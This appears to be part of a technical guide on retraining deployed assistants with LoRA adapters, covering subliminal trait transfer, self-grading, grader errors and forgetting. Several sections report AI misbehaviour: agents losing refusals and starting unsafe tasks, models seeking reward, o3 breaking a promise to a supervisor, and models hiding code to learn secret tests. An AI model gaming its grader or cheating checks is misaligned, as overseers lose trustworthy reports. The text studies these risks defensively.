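Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions in the training data and found only ordinary programming tasks. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the original 7-billion-weight Coder model on all the correct solutions. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning.

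This result is a concern for anyone who plans to fine-tune an assistant on its own best answers. A program had checked that the code in all of those solutions was correct, but it didn't test refusals, and the refusals got worse. Shao and colleagues suspect that the pressure to perform well on the task caused this, though one comparison between two training methods can't establish that. It may not matter much that the model wrote the data, since harmless data written by people can also erode refusals.

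Preference training on 1,000 pairs of answers from an existing safety dataset partly reversed the decline, raising the smaller Base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

The study's clearest example of lost refusals is SEAgent, which operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Another model sets it increasingly difficult tasks based on what it can already do. Training raised its success rate in the code editor VS Code from 13.0% to 40.5%. But in a safety test of 140 cases, the share in which it completed something unsafe also rose, from 39.5% to 55.3%. In cases involving phishing websites, the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, though each category had only about a dozen cases.

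In one case, a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into a normal video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused, but the trained agent opened an image editor and started the task. A more skilful agent will complete more tasks, including unsafe ones, so completion rates alone would overstate the loss of caution. But a judge model also found that the trained agent intended to carry out the unsafe task more often in most categories.

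### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking the content of training data may not be enough, even if the checker looks for the right problem. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait.

In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They delete every answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then names the owl more often than it did before fine-tuning when asked for its favourite animal. The same procedure can pass on a tendency to give malicious answers.

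Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain this by comparing how probable an answer r to a prompt p is with the biased instruction and with neutral ones:

G = log P(r | biased instruction, p) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction, p)

For example, if the owl instruction raises the probability of a number sequence from 2% to 3%, G is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The teacher writes such sequences more often than a neutral model would, so the average G in its data is positive. The student starts with the same weights, which link those sequences to a preference for owls in the same way. Training the student to make the sequences more probable therefore also slightly increases its preference for owls.

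Each example's push is weak and noisy. Across two models and two traits, the correlation between an example's G and the effect of training on it once was between 0.05 and 0.27. After 200 training steps, the correlation between a group's average G and the total movement was between 0.77 and 0.85. The trait comes from the combined effect of thousands of examples, so a person reading them one by one is unlikely to identify the ones responsible.

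A different student model mostly lacks these links. Liu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on number sequences from three model families and measured how often the students chose owls or gave malicious answers.

| Teacher | Owls, same model | Owls, other models | Malicious, same model | Malicious, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0–2.1% | 45.2% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Llama | 6.8% | 1.0–1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
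| Gemma | 29.3% | 0.8–2.1% | 8.2% | 0–0.8% |

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that recent work found traits can cross even between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. This may apply to a shop's customer conversations, which cover a much broader range than number sequences.

The strongest doubts about subliminal learning come from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which found that the effect depends on the adapter's rank and disappears with full fine-tuning. One Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it named them in 50.4% of answers with a rank-32 adapter but only 10.3% with a rank-512 adapter. Removing the system prompt during testing reduced the rank-32 result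 to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

The paper's results are more worrying for adapter retraining than its title suggests. A deployed assistant uses LoRA, often at the ranks where the effect occurs, and usually has the same system prompt in training and in service. The preference for wolves transferred under these conditions. The effect is also unpredictable. A rank-8 adapter chose wolves 97.9% of the time when a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT was present in both training and testing.

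### What successive adapters can inherit

Successive adapters for one service share a base model, so each new adapter is well suited to learning from text the previous one wrote. If the team continues training the previous adapter, any bad trait is already in the weights. The more surprising risk arises when the team starts from an empty adapter to remove the trait, because the new adapter may relearn it from the old one's text, even if the trait isn't visible there.

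Suppose the shop's adapter has learned to flatter customers. Staff withdraw it, delete every flattering answer from the logs, and train a new adapter from scratch on the remaining answers about parcels and invoices. If the old adapter wrote those answers, the new one may still pick up some of its tendency to flatter.

Nobody has shown this transfer in a live service. In most experiments, the teacher gets the trait from an instruction, whereas an old adapter gets it from training. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated transfer from both kinds of teacher, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that another study found a weaker effect when the teacher had been fine-tuned.

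The same paper tested chains of models, each trained on the output of the last. If the trait reached the first student, it then faded slowly but was still present in a later generation. The paper also discusses a study of seven traits, which mostly faded or held steady along such chains. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. Subliminal learning alone therefore seems more likely to preserve an unwanted trait for a while than to amplify it. But if customers reward a trait that would otherwise fade, their ratings can strengthen it in each round.

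Liu and colleagues have a defence against traits that the team can name. They measure how far the student has moved towards the trait during training and penalise any movement beyond a narrow band. In the Qwen model, this reduced malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% without lowering accuracy on the number task. In Llama, suppressing animal preferences lowered accuracy by around four percentage points.

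A more general method is to penalise the student for departing from its original word probabilities in any direction. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this works better early in training than late, but a stronger penalty makes the student learn less of its intended task. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, using this penalty to match their own method's suppression of malicious answers lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

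Neither test would detect a trait that nobody has thought to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tries to find such traits by training students on several different datasets from the same teacher and comparing how their weights change. The change that carries the trait is nearly identical each time, so averaging the weight changes preserves it and cancels much of what is specific to each task. Skills that all the datasets teach also remain in the average and can mask the trait.

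If the logs record which adapter wrote each answer, an easier precaution is to leave out every answer from an adapter that the team has withdrawn for bad behaviour, even the answers that look fine. The shop would lose some good examples, but it could replace them with answers from its staff or, less reliably, from a model with a different base.

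## Letting a model grade its own training data

Most of the training methods described so far need a grader, and the grader is often another language model because people are too slow. Suppose the shop trains its assistant by reinforcement learning on 5,000 questions a week, with 32 attempts at each. At a minute per answer, scoring all 160,000 answers would take 67 full-time people.

The shop can set up a model grader in three ways. The assistant can score its own answers when prompted to act as a judge. An earlier version of the assistant can score them, which requires few extra resources because that version is an old adapter file for the same base model. Or the shop can use a different model, perhaps from another company.

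### Self-rewarding training

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) argues for having a model score its own answers, because human ratings may limit it to what human raters can judge, and a separate grader with frozen weights can't improve during training. In each round, the model writes several answers to every question and scores them. Preference training then pushes it towards the answers it scored higher, and the updated model writes and grades the next batch.

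After three rounds, Llama 2 70B was better at both following instructions and grading. It beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. But the leaderboard's judge is also a language model, so part of the gain may come from preferences the two judges share.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) points out that self-grading has worked less well in mathematics. In one refinement, the model also judges its own judgements, but a model that doesn't know the right answer will often miss the mistake at both stages.

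*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) makes the theoretical case for the method, using a simple kind of self-grading in which an answer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Training tries to change the log-odds between two answers by the difference in their scores. At the simplest setting, this means that

new odds = (old odds)²

If the assistant gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. They become 2.25 after one round, 5.1 after two and 25.6 after three, at which point the assistant gives the more common answer 96% of the time. Its accuracy on this question has therefore risen from 60% to 96% if that answer is right, but its error rate has risen by the same amount if the answer is wrong.

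### How accurate a self-grader has to be

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights on the models' own verdicts for three rounds. They counted an answer as good if GPT-5 approved it. On safety questions, three of the models improved a little, but the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 88.6% good answers to 45.4%. Its verdicts agreed with GPT-5's in 71.8% of cases at the start and 44.4% at the end.

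To test whether poor grading causes such declines, Zhu and colleagues reversed some of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's correct verdicts in one run and corrected some of its wrong ones in another.

| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in good answers after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Some wrong verdicts corrected | +5.7 points |
| 84.8% (verdicts unaltered) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
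| About 76% | −6.1 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

A grader that is right four times out of five can therefore be barely good enough, although the threshold varies with the model and the task. The reversed verdicts were also random, whereas a real grader tends to repeat the same mistakes. That is probably worse, because a model can learn a consistent pattern more easily than noise.

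At 72.1% agreement, most of the damage came from the grader changing along with the model. After an identical first round, the self-graded model lost another 12.8 points, while a copy with a frozen grader lost only 0.1. The self-graded model uses the same weights to answer and to grade, so a bad verdict leads to a bad update, which can make later verdicts worse. At 17.0% agreement, the self-graded model lost another 48.8 points and the copy with the frozen grader lost another 6.0, so a frozen grader still does harm if it is bad enough.

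Zhu and colleagues also found a way to protect a self-grader. Before each round, they work out which directions of weight change would alter the model's verdicts on 16 fixed answers, then halve the part of every update that lies in those directions. With this method, Llama-3.2-3B gave 84.4% good answers instead of 45.4%, while the other three models scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower. A team that uses adapters can more simply load an old adapter whenever it needs a verdict.

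### Errors the grader can't see

Freezing the grader keeps its mistakes constant, but the assistant can still learn to make more of the errors that the grader misses. Suppose 8% of the assistant's answers contain obvious errors, such as a wrong delivery date, and the grader catches all of them. Another 2% contain convincing errors, such as an invented warranty clause, which the grader rates as good. Each round of training halves the obvious errors and increases the convincing ones by half.

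| Round | Obvious errors (all the grader sees) | Convincing errors | True error rate | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 2% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 4% | 3% | 7% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 2% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 1% | 6.8% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 10.6% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 15.2% | 15.4% | 15.2% |

The true error rate fell from 10% to 6.5% in the first two rounds and then rose to 15.4%, while the error rate measured by the grader fell from 8% to 0.25%. Comparing the model with a reference version doesn't help if the same grader scores both, because the comparison will show the same false improvement.

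Staff could find the problem by reading a random sample of the answers that the grader approved. In a sample of 400, they would expect about 9 wrong answers before training, 18 after round 2 and 27 after round 3. The doubling might still be chance, but the tripling is very unlikely to be. If they instead sampled from all the answers, they would expect 40 errors at the start and 31 in round 3, which would look like an improvement. Errors in this sample would be lowest in round 2, and the rise after that would become reasonably clear only in round 4.

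The best time for this audit is before the first round of retraining. The 9 wrong answers already show what kind of error the grader misses, and the shop can give it the actual warranty text before the assistant learns from the grader's mistakes.

Removing obvious errors can explain only a little of the growth in convincing ones. If all the obvious errors disappeared and nothing else changed, the convincing ones would make up 2 out of 92 answers, or 2.2%. To reach 3%, they must on average get higher scores than correct answers, perhaps because an invented clause sounds more definite than an honest "I'll check".

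*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses such side effects with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let z be 1 if an answer contains a convincing error and 0 otherwise. Let w be the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. Since probabilities add up to 1, the average of w is 1, and

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If training multiplies the probability of convincing errors by 1.5, the covariance is 0.02 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.01, which is the rise from 2% to 3%. A trait can therefore spread without anyone rewarding it directly, as long as it is more common in answers that score well. The constant factor of 1.5 is an invention for this example, and real growth would have to slow down eventually.

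### Do models favour their own work?

A model that grades its own answers may also score them too high. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work.

Some of the older evidence that models favor their own answers is weaker than it looks. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that earlier tests did not separate bias from quality. A strong model comparing its answers with a much weaker model's should prefer its own every time, so a test that only counts these preferences will wrongly show bias.

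*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models favour their own outputs when grading against a list of specific criteria. Some self-preference remained even among the outputs most familiar to the judges, meaning those easiest for them to predict, although an earlier theory had attributed the bias to familiarity alone. On a measure where 1 means no bias, the result was 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for health questions. When judges recognised a program as their own, the figure was 1.88.

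The name on an answer seems to matter less. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok judged cybersecurity plans written by language models. The researchers swapped the labels, for example putting Claude's name on ChatGPT's plan. Over 108 comparisons, a judge's own name on a plan made no difference on average. Hiding names is therefore unlikely to remove the bias if models recognise their own style. An old adapter on the same base model is probably not a neutral judge for the shop either, because it likely writes much like the new one.

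### Different models, same mistakes

A grader that is a different model from the assistant should be less biased towards the assistant's style, but it can still make the same mistakes as the assistant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had models grade one another by comparing answers with their own. A judge that gets a question wrong accepts the same wrong answer from another model. As a result, judges overestimated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. They underestimated more accurate models, so a grader can penalise an assistant for learning something the grader doesn't know.

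Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly errors correlated between pairs of judges in a group of ten. The average correlation was 0.21, and it was higher among the most accurate frontier models, even ones from different companies.

A correlation of 0.21 may sound harmless. Suppose that two judges are each wrong about 10% of answers. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 1% of the time. With the correlation, the figure is

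0.1² + 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.9%

which is almost three times as high. Adding more judges helps less and less. When a team averages their scores, ten judges with this correlation are worth about as much as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

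Switching to another kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models. The maker of one decision model warns that it may read negations too literally. Language models explicitly told to watch for this still repeated nearly all of that decision model's confident errors. The paper doesn't establish the cause, which could be shared training data, unstated grading conventions or disagreements among the human raters. In the last two cases, the judges may not be wholly to blame.

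### Learning what the grader wants

In the shop example, training makes particular errors more common because they happen to score well. A more capable model could learn the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Researchers call this reward-seeking, and it is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour.

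In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They made two copies of the model and trained each with a rank-32 LoRA adapter on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. If the copies then differ in behavior, each leaning toward what it believes its grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking.

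They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
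|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial questions of programming style, even when the documents said that users or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and EU law, the results changed much less over the run, so the increase was specific to the grader.

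More training may not stop a model from seeking reward. If the model correctly predicts what its grader will reward, it gets full marks and training has nothing to correct. If the grader catches it misbehaving, it may only learn more precisely what the grader checks. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports on models trained in four games with built-in loopholes, including one in which the model evaluates itself. These models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

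The o3 result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too limited to produce it, or o3's may have been unusual, but two models are too few to tell.

The variety of the training tasks could be one reason for such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. The intuition is that if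 10,000 training updates are spread over ten kinds of task, the tricks specific to each kind get 1,000 updates, and if they are spread over 1,000 kinds, those tricks get only ten, whereas a strategy of pleasing the grader can benefit from all 10,000 in both cases.

If the prediction is right, an adapter trained only on refunds and deliveries is less at risk than a frontier model trained on a wide range of data. Broader training data, a common remedy for other problems, could then increase the risk.

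Reward-seeking can also make a model's behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour after deployment. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most easily cheated tasks it could find. The model cheated on graded tasks, but it refused ordinary users' dangerous requests as reliably as the normal version. It agreed to some dangerous requests when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

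### Checkable answers, outside graders and human audits

Automatic grading can still be useful when a program can check the result, such as by looking up a refund in the payment records, because the verdict then doesn't depend on how convincing the answer sounds. The Absolute Zero models improved considerably at programming with this kind of grading, though they also stopped refusing some requests they had refused before.

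Models can also pass a check without doing the task. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by the evaluator METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. Newer models cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the startup Gray Swan, which gave models 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other companies cheated more than 10% of the time. At those rates, 5,000 training tasks would produce 40 false successes from GPT-6.2 Astra and 205 from Claude Fable 5.2. Ordinary tasks probably offer fewer opportunities to cheat, but training would reward every false success that the check missed.

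Good evidence also supports using an outside grader. When Zhu and colleagues corrected some of the Llama model's verdicts to match GPT-5's, 95.6% of its answers were good, compared with 92.2% when it relied on its own verdicts. However, GPT-5 also gave the final marks, so any errors it missed wouldn't show up in this comparison. The shop could send the outside grader just a sample of answers, plus any on which the assistant's verdict is uncertain.

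Finding those errors requires a little human review. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share before a team relies on their votes. For the shop, reviewing 400 approved answers at five minutes each would take about 33 hours, most of one employee's week. The employee should check each answer against the warranty, the order and the payment records, because a person who reads only the conversation could easily miss the same invented clause that the grader missed.

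## Training the next adapter without losing old skills

Once the shop has examples it trusts, it must decide which weights to start from. It can keep training last week's adapter, or train a new one from the frozen base model on all the examples so far. It can also merge each finished adapter into the base model and train a new one on top, or keep several adapters and route each request to one of them.

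| Choice | Training data each round | Old skills | Undoing a bad round | Drift in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep training one adapter | New examples | Fade without old examples in the mix | Load last round's adapter | Builds up in the adapter |
| Train a fresh adapter | All examples so far | Safest, if the data covers them | Drop the bad examples and retrain | Starts from zero, but can return through the data |
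| Merge and start another | New examples | Fade, perhaps fastest | Restore a saved copy of the merged model | Builds up in more and more directions |
| Keep several and route | New examples, usually for one adapter | Survive if requests reach the right adapter | Restore or remove one adapter | Builds up separately in each adapter |

Training a fresh adapter costs the most. With 5,000 new examples a week, the other choices need 260,000 training examples a year. Retraining on everything each week needs

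5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 52) = 6.89 million

which is 26.5 times as many. Doing it once a month needs only 6.5 times as many, so a team could make cheap weekly updates and replace them with a fresh adapter every month.

### Carrying on with the same adapter

Early evidence that LoRA limits forgetting was encouraging. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) trained models on programming or maths and then measured their average score on unrelated tests. After instruction training on code, models forgot less with a rank-64 adapter than with full fine-tuning, scoring 0.509 against 0.414. But in maths, a rank-256 adapter led to almost as much forgetting as full fine-tuning (0.567 against 0.559).

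Those models were each trained on one subject, whereas a deployed adapter may be trained on dozens of batches in a row. *GAIN* (2026) used LoRA to train Mistral-7B on eight kinds of text in turn and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Right after training on the first kind of text, perplexity on that text was 30.9% lower than before the LoRA training. After three more rounds, the model predicted that text worse than it had originally, with perplexity 5.7% above the starting level. By the end, perplexity was 44.4% above that level.

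Part of the problem is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, compared settings for supervised fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. When they taught it to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points on older skills. A team that looks only at the new task would pick the higher learning rate and larger batches, and lose more of the older skills.

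*GAIN* also tested a lower learning rate that caused almost no forgetting after one subject, but average forgetting still reached 10.2% after eight. The paper promotes a rival to LoRA, but the result is plausible because losses too small to notice in one round can add up. Joshi and colleagues' longest sequence had three tasks, and they leave low-rank training for future work.

Their method for choosing settings is still useful. It adds the gain on the new task to the change in older skills and picks the settings with the highest total. Using three tests of older skills led to the same choices as using all nine. Most of the losses were in written output such as code, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable, so a team that relies on multiple-choice tests could miss most of the damage.

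### Mixing in old examples

Replay takes less compute than retraining on everything. If the shop adds 5,000 stored examples to each week's 5,000 new ones, each round takes twice as much compute as training on the new examples alone, but that amount doesn't grow over time.

The model can generate the old examples itself, so they don't have to be stored. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a tiny model, with 2 million weights, on four number tasks such as sorting and addition, one after another. Before each new task, the researchers saved a copy of the model and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks. Mixing these into the training data eliminated forgetting. This could help a company that has to delete old conversations, although text from an earlier adapter can pass on that adapter's unwanted traits.

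Replay can help with the new task too. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) reports that mixing general text into the training of models with 8 billion weights raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, protects only what those examples cover. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a system that adds more replay when the model gets worse at predicting the replayed text, so it can't react to losses that don't show up in that text. If a shop's stored conversations are all in English, its assistant's Spanish can deteriorate without triggering any extra replay.

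### Merging removes the low-rank limit

Suppose that the shop trains a rank-16 adapter every week and merges it into the base model. After 50 weeks, the weight matrix is

W₅₀ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B₅₀A₅₀

Putting the 50 B matrices side by side and stacking the 50 A matrices turns this sum into a single product. The combined B matrix has 50 × 16 = 800 columns, so the total change can reach rank 800. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, 256 such merges could change the output in every possible direction. If the shop instead keeps training one rank-16 adapter, the total change never exceeds rank 16.

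A team that merges each adapter into the model can't rely on the adapters' small size to keep the model close to its original base. Even a single low-rank adapter can cause drift, because its weights can keep growing during training. Merging 50 rank-16 adapters can produce a total change of rank 800, or less if several adapters change the same directions.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested this procedure on RoBERTa, a small language model that sorts text into categories. They trained it on six datasets in turn, merging the adapter after each one and starting a new one. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first dataset. As training continued, LoRA lost earlier skills much faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks lost the most.

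Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute this forgetting to the way LoRA changes a model's weight matrices. A weight matrix amplifies signals more in some directions than in others. LoRA tends to add strong directions unlike any in the original matrix, which the researchers call intruder dimensions, and every merge adds more. In a Llama 2 model trained on maths, they reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its original strength. This undid a third of the forgetting and lowered maths accuracy by only 0.1%. They conclude that keeping adapters separate is safer than combining them.

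The effect of rank therefore depends on whether a single adapter is trained or several are merged in sequence. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that once an adapter can represent what the new task requires, extra rank increases forgetting without helping further. That favours a modest rank for a single adapter, but low ranks did worst when Shuttleworth and colleagues merged adapters one after another.

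Merging also makes a single bad round hard to undo. The shop can subtract B₁₀A₁₀ in week 50, but it trained the next 40 adapters on weights that included B₁₀A₁₀, and they may not work properly without it. It can restore the model from week 9, but then it loses 40 weeks of good corrections.

Some apparent forgetting comes from a mistake in the merge. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) examined adapters from public collections. One, labelled as a programming adapter for Llama 3.1, changed the weights so little that it had almost no effect. Two of the four adapters for a Mistral model belonged to a different version of the base. A team that merges every week creates a new base version each time, so it should record which version each adapter needs.

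### Sleepy Coder

In February 2026, Software Wrighter Lab tried nightly adapter retraining on a small scale with Sleepy Coder, an agent that repairs errors in Rust programs. *Towards Continuous LLM Learning (1)* describes the agent, which uses a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. During the day, the system logs the agent's failures and the fixes that worked, and at night it trains adapters on them. The test consists of 30 small repair tasks.

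| Method | Pass rate | Tasks passed | Previously passed tasks that now fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.3% | 22 | – |
| Plain LoRA | 60.0% | 18 | "many" |
| LoRA on seven failure patterns | 63.3% | 19 | 4 or more |
| Replay | 70.0% | 21 | 2 |
| Share, coefficients only | 66.7% | 20 | 2 |
| Share, complete method | 73.3% | 22 | 0 |

Each task counts for 3.3 percentage points, so plain LoRA's drop of 13.3 points is a net loss of four tasks. If training broke exactly four tasks and fixed none, all four changes would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Replay and the complete Share method differ by only one task, which is too little to choose between them. Still, plain LoRA's loss is consistent with the larger experiments, and no method beat the untrained model.

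### How Share works

Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning*, start from the idea that adapters for similar tasks mostly use the same few directions. Their method, Share, puts the B matrices of the existing adapters side by side and finds the k directions that best describe them. It does the same for the A matrices. It then freezes these directions and learns only how much of each to use:

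W' = W + (βε_β)(αε_α)ᵀ

The matrices β and α hold the shared directions, while ε_β and ε_α hold the coefficients for one task. Each coefficient matrix has k rows and p columns. With k = 32 and p = 8, the two coefficient matrices have 2 × 32 × 8 = 512 numbers to train, compared with 131,072 for a rank-16 adapter on a 4096 by 4096 matrix.

A new task may need a direction that the shared set lacks, so Share trains a few temporary directions, stacks the result with reconstructions of all the old adapters, and picks the best k directions again. It then recalculates every task's coefficients without using old training data. But Share keeps only approximations of the old adapters, and each update can make them a little less accurate. In a test on Mistral-7B that added 50 adapters in batches, the score on the first tasks fell from 83.7 to 76.2 after ten updates, while later tasks kept at least 95%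 of their original scores.

Share can also avoid forgetting by learning less in the first place. On six language tasks, it averaged 78.7, compared with 83.4 for six separate LoRA adapters. On one task it scored 68.4, against 86.8 for a separate adapter, and then kept that score. Share matched the separate adapters only after extra training on data from the earlier tasks. Kaushik and colleagues use training on all the tasks together, much like the shop's option of a fresh adapter trained on everything, as the upper limit for their method.

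The complete Share method caused no regressions in Sleepy Coder, but it also fixed no failures. The follow-up, Software Wrighter Lab's *Towards Continuous LLM Learning (2)* (2026), reports two bugs that had blocked proper training. The first set both coefficient matrices to zero at the start, so neither could be updated. LoRA avoids this by starting only B at zero. The second left half the coefficients untrained. The earlier 73.3% result may therefore show only that an adapter causes few regressions when it learns little.

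After the repairs, the untrained model passed 46.7% of the 30 tasks, down from 73.3%. The follow-up doesn't explain the change, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. Averaging the coefficients of all the adapters gave 50.0%, as did routing, which chooses coefficients to match each error. Averaging fixed two tasks but broke one, while routing fixed one without breaking any because it used the untrained model when no adapter matched the error. Software Wrighter Lab says that routing prevents forgetting, but the evidence is one task, and the lab had not yet tested learning in sequence.

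### Routing among several adapters

*Route, Reuse, Repurpose*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, provides better evidence for routing. Its system, CaLLM, keeps a limited pool of adapters. For each batch of requests, the frozen base model produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. CaLLM compares this embedding with the average embedding stored for each adapter. If one is close enough, CaLLM uses and trains that adapter. Otherwise, it creates a new adapter or, if the pool is full, overwrites the least-used one.

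In *CaLLM*, Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on eight very different tasks in turn. The last column below shows how much scores on earlier tasks changed as the model learned later ones.

| Method | Average score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.29 | – |
| One adapter, trained on each task in turn | 0.16 | −0.21 |
| Replay from a fixed store | 0.15 | −0.18 |
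| O-LoRA, which gives each task separate directions | 0.15 | −0.11 |
| CaLLM | 0.41 | +0.01 |

One adapter trained in sequence ended up worse than no adapter. Replay hardly helped, although it had eliminated forgetting in the tiny model, so a team can't assume that whatever amount of replay it chooses will be enough.

Routing works less well when too many unrelated tasks share an adapter. With eight adapters for the eight tasks, CaLLM forgot nothing. With six, it combined two similar maths tasks and forgot little. With four, it put question answering, opinion detection and maths in the same adapter, and scores on earlier tasks fell by 0.19. With two, they fell by 0.25.

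The order of the data matters too. When small batches from all the tasks arrived in random order, four adapters did slightly better than eight (0.42 against 0.39). Celik and colleagues suggest that alternating between related tasks acts as a form of replay. A shop's daily questions are mixed in much the same way, so the shop may need fewer adapters than it has topics if it trains on the questions in mixed order.

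The router used only about 0.5% of the training computation. But it chose an adapter once per task or batch, whereas a live assistant has to choose for each customer, often from one short message. That would take more computation and probably cause more mistakes. Overwriting the least-used adapter is also risky, because rare requests can be important. The shop might want to protect its adapter for reports of dangerous products, even if customers rarely need it.

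### Does learning from its own answers protect a model?

The training method also affects forgetting, whichever weights the shop starts from. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. The table gives their results, in percentage points, for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. A negative loss is an improvement.

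| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on other tasks | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the training data and trained only on the correct ones. Answers written once, before training began, weren't enough.

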